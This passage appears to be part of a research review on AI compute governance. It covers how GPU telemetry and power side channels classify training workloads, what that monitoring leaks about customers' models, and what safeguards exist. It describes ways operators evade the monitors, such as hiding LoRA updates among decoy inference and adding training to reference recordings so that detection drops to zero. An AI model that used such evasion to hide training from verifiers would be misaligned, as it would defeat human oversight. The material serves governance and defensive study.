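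Rahman and Tajdari's classifier provides some evidence that the counters differ between models. Its second stage does not use the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed, partly to avoid overfitting to the specific models in the training data. That precaution would be unnecessary if every model produced the same levels. Their recordings include 264 runs of language models answering requests, with models from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-R1, so they could train another classifier to identify the model and measure its accuracy. They call the telemetry both "content-agnostic" and private, but without such a test only the first description is well supported.

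*Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) applies a stricter standard. It proposes collecting performance counters from GPUs in everyday use to help chip designers improve their products. It examines how accurately the counters reveal the running application, and requires that users' applications be protected. Nine counters that could identify a customer's model would not meet that requirement.

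### Would a lower sampling rate protect customers?

Gargiulo and Kulp could discard all but one in 256 of their current readings and still identify 94.6% of recordings correctly. A verifier might conclude that sampling slowly protects customers at almost no cost. But other researchers have reconstructed layers from slower recordings than that:

| Experiment | Readings per second | Signal | Result |
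|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | Nine counters, nine GPU types | Training or not, 98.2% |
| Energon | 7 | Power and temperature, A40 | Family of a known language model, up to 95% |
| DeepTheft | 1,000 | Energy counter, CPU | Layers, NLD 0.0025 |
| ModelSpy | 10,000 | Radio, consumer GPUs | Layers, NLD 0.14 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 38,000 | Supply current, H200 | Training, inference or non-AI, 94.6% |
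| Maia and colleagues | 47,000 | Magnetic field at the cable, Titan V | Layers, NLD 0.118 |

The slowest rate that Gargiulo and Kulp tested is nearly four times ModelSpy's, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that their recordings reveal layers. ModelSpy averaged its readings from 8 million radio samples a second, whereas the components between the cable and the chip smooth out fast changes in the supply current. The magnetic sensor at the cable is a closer comparison because it also followed the current, but it measured small networks on an older card. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their H200 recordings, but nobody has reported looking for layers in them.

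The time a layer takes to run is a better guide to which rates are safe. The table assumes that the earlier model with 4 billion weights has 36 identical layers and is training on eight texts of 512 tokens on an ideal A100. In the last row, the same model is instead answering a single request, which requires reading all 8 gigabytes of weights for each token.

| Event | Ideal duration | Readings at 38,000 per second | At 10,000 | At 100 |
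|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training step | 342 ms | 13,000 | 3,420 | 34 |
| Optimizer update | 27 ms | 1,026 | 270 | 2 or 3 |
| One layer, forward pass | 2.9 ms | 111 | 29 | Usually none |
| One generated token | 3.9 ms | 149 | 39 | Usually none |

A recording at 38,000 readings a second has ample time resolution to show single layers. At 100 readings a second, the layers blur together, but the optimizer update, which is the best sign of training, could still be visible. A rate near 100 might therefore reveal training without exposing single layers, though everything happens faster on an H200. But the current differed most between phases at frequencies below 200 hertz, and capturing that full range requires 400 readings a second, or about one per layer in this example. Nobody has tested how well a training detector works on supply current at such rates.

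How the verifier slows the sampling also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at the full rate and discarded readings afterwards. This is a good way to find out how much detail the classifier needs, but it wouldn't protect a customer, because the probe would already have captured the full signal. A filter in the probe that removes fast changes before recording would be safer.

Without such a filter, even one reading a second could in principle reveal fine detail, because training repeats the same step. If each reading is a brief snapshot that catches the step at a different point, 3,600 readings in an hour would sample a 342-millisecond step about every 0.1 milliseconds. Oscilloscopes display fast repeating signals this way. It would work only if the steps were very regular and the observer knew their timing precisely. It would be harder with NVML's power readings, because the sensor averages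 over many milliseconds, which a probe without a filter does not do.

### What a cloud provider can already see

To bill its customers, a provider has to know who they are, which GPUs they rent and for how long. It also measures power and cooling to keep the building running. Rahman and Tajdari report that *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) profiled the power use of language models across Microsoft's Azure cloud to help plan its energy supply, and found that inference uses less power than training. The data a provider routinely collects therefore partly reveals the first two rows of the exposure table.

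A provider's access to NVML depends on how it rents out the GPU. If a customer's virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, NVIDIA's driver and NVML normally run inside that machine. The provider may then have only what the server measures separately, such as power and temperature. If the provider runs the driver itself, it can read all nine counters.

Without confidential computing, a provider can in principle read a customer's weights and prompts, because it controls the hardware that holds them. Contracts and law may forbid this, but telemetry adds little to what the provider could find out. Passing the same telemetry to a regulator or a foreign inspector would be a much bigger change.

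Under confidential computing, power and timing become the provider's best remaining sources of information about its customers. If customers followed NVIDIA's advice to disable telemetry in this mode, a monitor based on NVML would lose its readings for the customers who care most about secrecy, unless the rules required them to leave telemetry on. A probe outside the GPU would keep working either way.

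### What governance proposals would collect

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls verification the most technically demanding kind of mechanism it considers. It describes verification as balancing sufficient evidence of compliance against confidentiality for commercial and national security interests. Proposals differ in how much customer information they need and who sees it.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce the rules. Verification means checking the customer's identity, classifying the workload and accounting for the computing power used. None of these requires recovering the model's layers or weights. The identity comes from the contract, the amount of computing can be estimated from the number of GPUs and the hours of use, and the classification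 needs only a label. This arrangement limits who sees the customer's activity, since the provider already sees much of it, but it gives the provider a reason to keep records that it might otherwise delete.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes workload certificates that rely on hardware security features. When loading a workload, the operator declares whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and usage data. System software on the cluster then checks whether the models, data and code have the required properties, for example by verifying the results of safety evaluations. The verifier could then receive a certificate instead of the data. This software has access to much more of the customer's work than a power probe does, so confidentiality depends on what it passes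 on.

Baker and colleagues also propose running permitted work on the verifier's own hardware and recording its power signatures. The verifier would need the customer's workload or something very similar. Kimpson recorded the signatures on the monitored GPU instead, so the customer doesn't have to hand over the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses a register of everything the chips have done. If the register is correct and accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few are left for a prohibited training run. A verifier could check some entries by running the declared work again, but only in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak that work. Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order". Classifying workloads from high-level chip measurements would disclose less, but they expect such methods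 to be difficult to make robust against cheating.

### WAVE and the size of a model

WAVE, by Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), checks claims that a model is at least or at most a certain size. A customer who pays for a large model could use it to make sure the provider isn't running a smaller one. The code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, reads performance counters while a language model processes a prompt and generates a token.

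The counters help because a model's dimensions determine how much data its matrix products read. In a standard transformer layer with vectors of length d, three d × d matrices calculate the queries, keys and values used in attention. With two-byte weights, reading them moves:

bytes = 3 × d² × 2

For d = 1,024, this is 6.3 megabytes. If the counter reads 3% too high, at 6.5 megabytes, solving for d gives 1,041, and the nearest multiple of 64 is still 1,024. Counting the layers as well gives a good estimate of the model's size.

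WAVE then searches for a model that contradicts the claim but still fits the counter readings, and the claim fails if it finds one. Xu and colleagues tested WAVE on claims of 0.75 and 1.25 times the true model size, using GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100. They also tested cheating by splitting layers into smaller matrix products to make a model look smaller than it is.

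Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 87% to 93% for WAVE, using 24 counters. They describe its task as identifying inference workloads, but the published code checks limits on size, so the percentages may not measure how reliable those checks are. They also report a slowdown of 1,200% to 5,300%, because WAVE uses Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for debugging GPU kernels. At that rate, a one-second job would take 13 to 54 seconds, so WAVE may suit occasional checks but not continuous monitoring.

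WAVE works by narrowing down the model's dimensions, which are hyperparameters, although its paper's title calls it "privacy-preserving". Like the NVML monitor, it doesn't need to read weights or prompts. Hu and colleagues presented DeepSniffer, which relied on much the same relationship between memory traffic and layer size, as an attack. A customer who wants to keep the architecture secret would have to trust whoever runs the check to report only whether the claim passed.

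### Safeguards and what they cost the verifier

Slow sampling loses evidence that could expose disguised training. One way to hide training is to update only LoRA's small set of extra weights and surround each update with decoy inference. In Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings, the update took up about 1% of the time. A classifier trained on other disguises but not this one detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding the rule that looks for a brief quiet spell raised the detection rate to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second and detected 42.6% of cases of their hardest version of this disguise, although their cheater also knew how an earlier classifier worked.

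Gargiulo and Kulp tested lower sampling rates only on undisguised work, so their figures don't show how much slower sampling would help a cheater. Slower sampling could especially weaken the quiet-spell rule, which uses high-frequency noise to recognize an idle GPU. A recording with 38,000 readings a second would miss much of that noise, including a tone at 500 kilohertz.

A second safeguard is to compute the label on site and discard the trace. Five seconds of readings at Gargiulo and Kulp's full rate take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per reading, while the label needs only two bits. The device should also delete the 30 numbers that the classifier uses, since nobody knows whether they could identify a model. The labels still show when a customer started and stopped training, so reporting a daily total would disclose less than reporting a label every five seconds.

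But a verifier can't reanalyze a discarded trace with a better method. Gargiulo and Kulp's original classifier, trained without disguised runs, caught 30% to 74% of the diluted LoRA runs. With the quiet-spell rule, it caught 90% to 100% of them in the same recordings. If a device had kept only the labels, the missed runs would have gone undetected. A wrongly accused customer would also have no recording to dispute the label with.

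Discarding reference recordings is especially risky. Kimpson found that an operator could defeat the monitor by running a little training while the verifier recorded permitted work. The alarm threshold was set from 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, reduced to zero the detection of hidden training that shared the GPU with inference without either pausing. The monitor still recognized more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with a known training job would not have revealed the problem. An inspector who had kept the reference recordings might still find the extra training in them.

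Both sides also have to trust the device that computes the label. The verifier worries that the operator has altered it, and the customer worries that it secretly keeps the trace. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that turns detailed records of a workload into a general claim automatically, on the device. They acknowledge that this works only if the claim can be stated precisely enough. A rule against training above a certain number of operations is much easier to automate than a rule against "dangerous" training.

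The label could also come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers TEEs a possible way to monitor AI while preserving users' privacy, but doubts whether their security assumptions are acceptable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, TEEs are vulnerable to power and timing analysis, so a TEE used to protect customers from side channels could leak their data through side channels of its own.

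As a compromise between keeping every trace and discarding traces immediately, a verifier could keep them for a limited time. For 10,000 GPUs, a month of electrical current readings takes up about 500 petabytes at the full rate, or 2 petabytes at 38,000 readings a second. A month of labels, at one byte every five seconds, takes up 5 gigabytes. The verifier could therefore keep traces for a month and labels for longer, but at the end of a three-month training run it could not re-examine the traces from the early part.

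The traces could also stay with the operator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for network traffic, in which devices on the cables compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, so an auditor who has it can later demand the original data and check that nobody has altered it. The data then goes to a facility designed to protect its privacy. For traces of electrical current, a verifier could keep the hashes and request the operator's recordings only after an alarm. An operator with something to hide could still delete a recording, so the rules would have to treat a missing one as a violation.

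Limiting the verifier's access slows its work and makes it less independent. If a claim can't be checked automatically, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative study the records in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and take away only what they can remember. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that confidential data should never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, and that the verifier should receive only information agreed in advance. That protects customers well, but it requires strict physical security at the site and limits what an inspector can do after finding something the agreement doesn't cover.

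*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, reveal too little about whether an operator is following the rules, and calls for evidence about individual workloads. If that is right, a treaty's verifiers would need more than the information in the top rows of the exposure table, and customers' privacy would depend more on the limits on data access and retention.

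False alarms also affect privacy, because each one gives an inspector a reason to look more closely at a customer who did nothing wrong. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a workload is training, so its user can choose the threshold for an alarm. They expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every training run, and a cloud provider to prefer fewer to avoid flagging legitimate customers. If an alarm gave an inspector access to the stored trace, the threshold would also determine how many innocent customers' traces the inspector could read.
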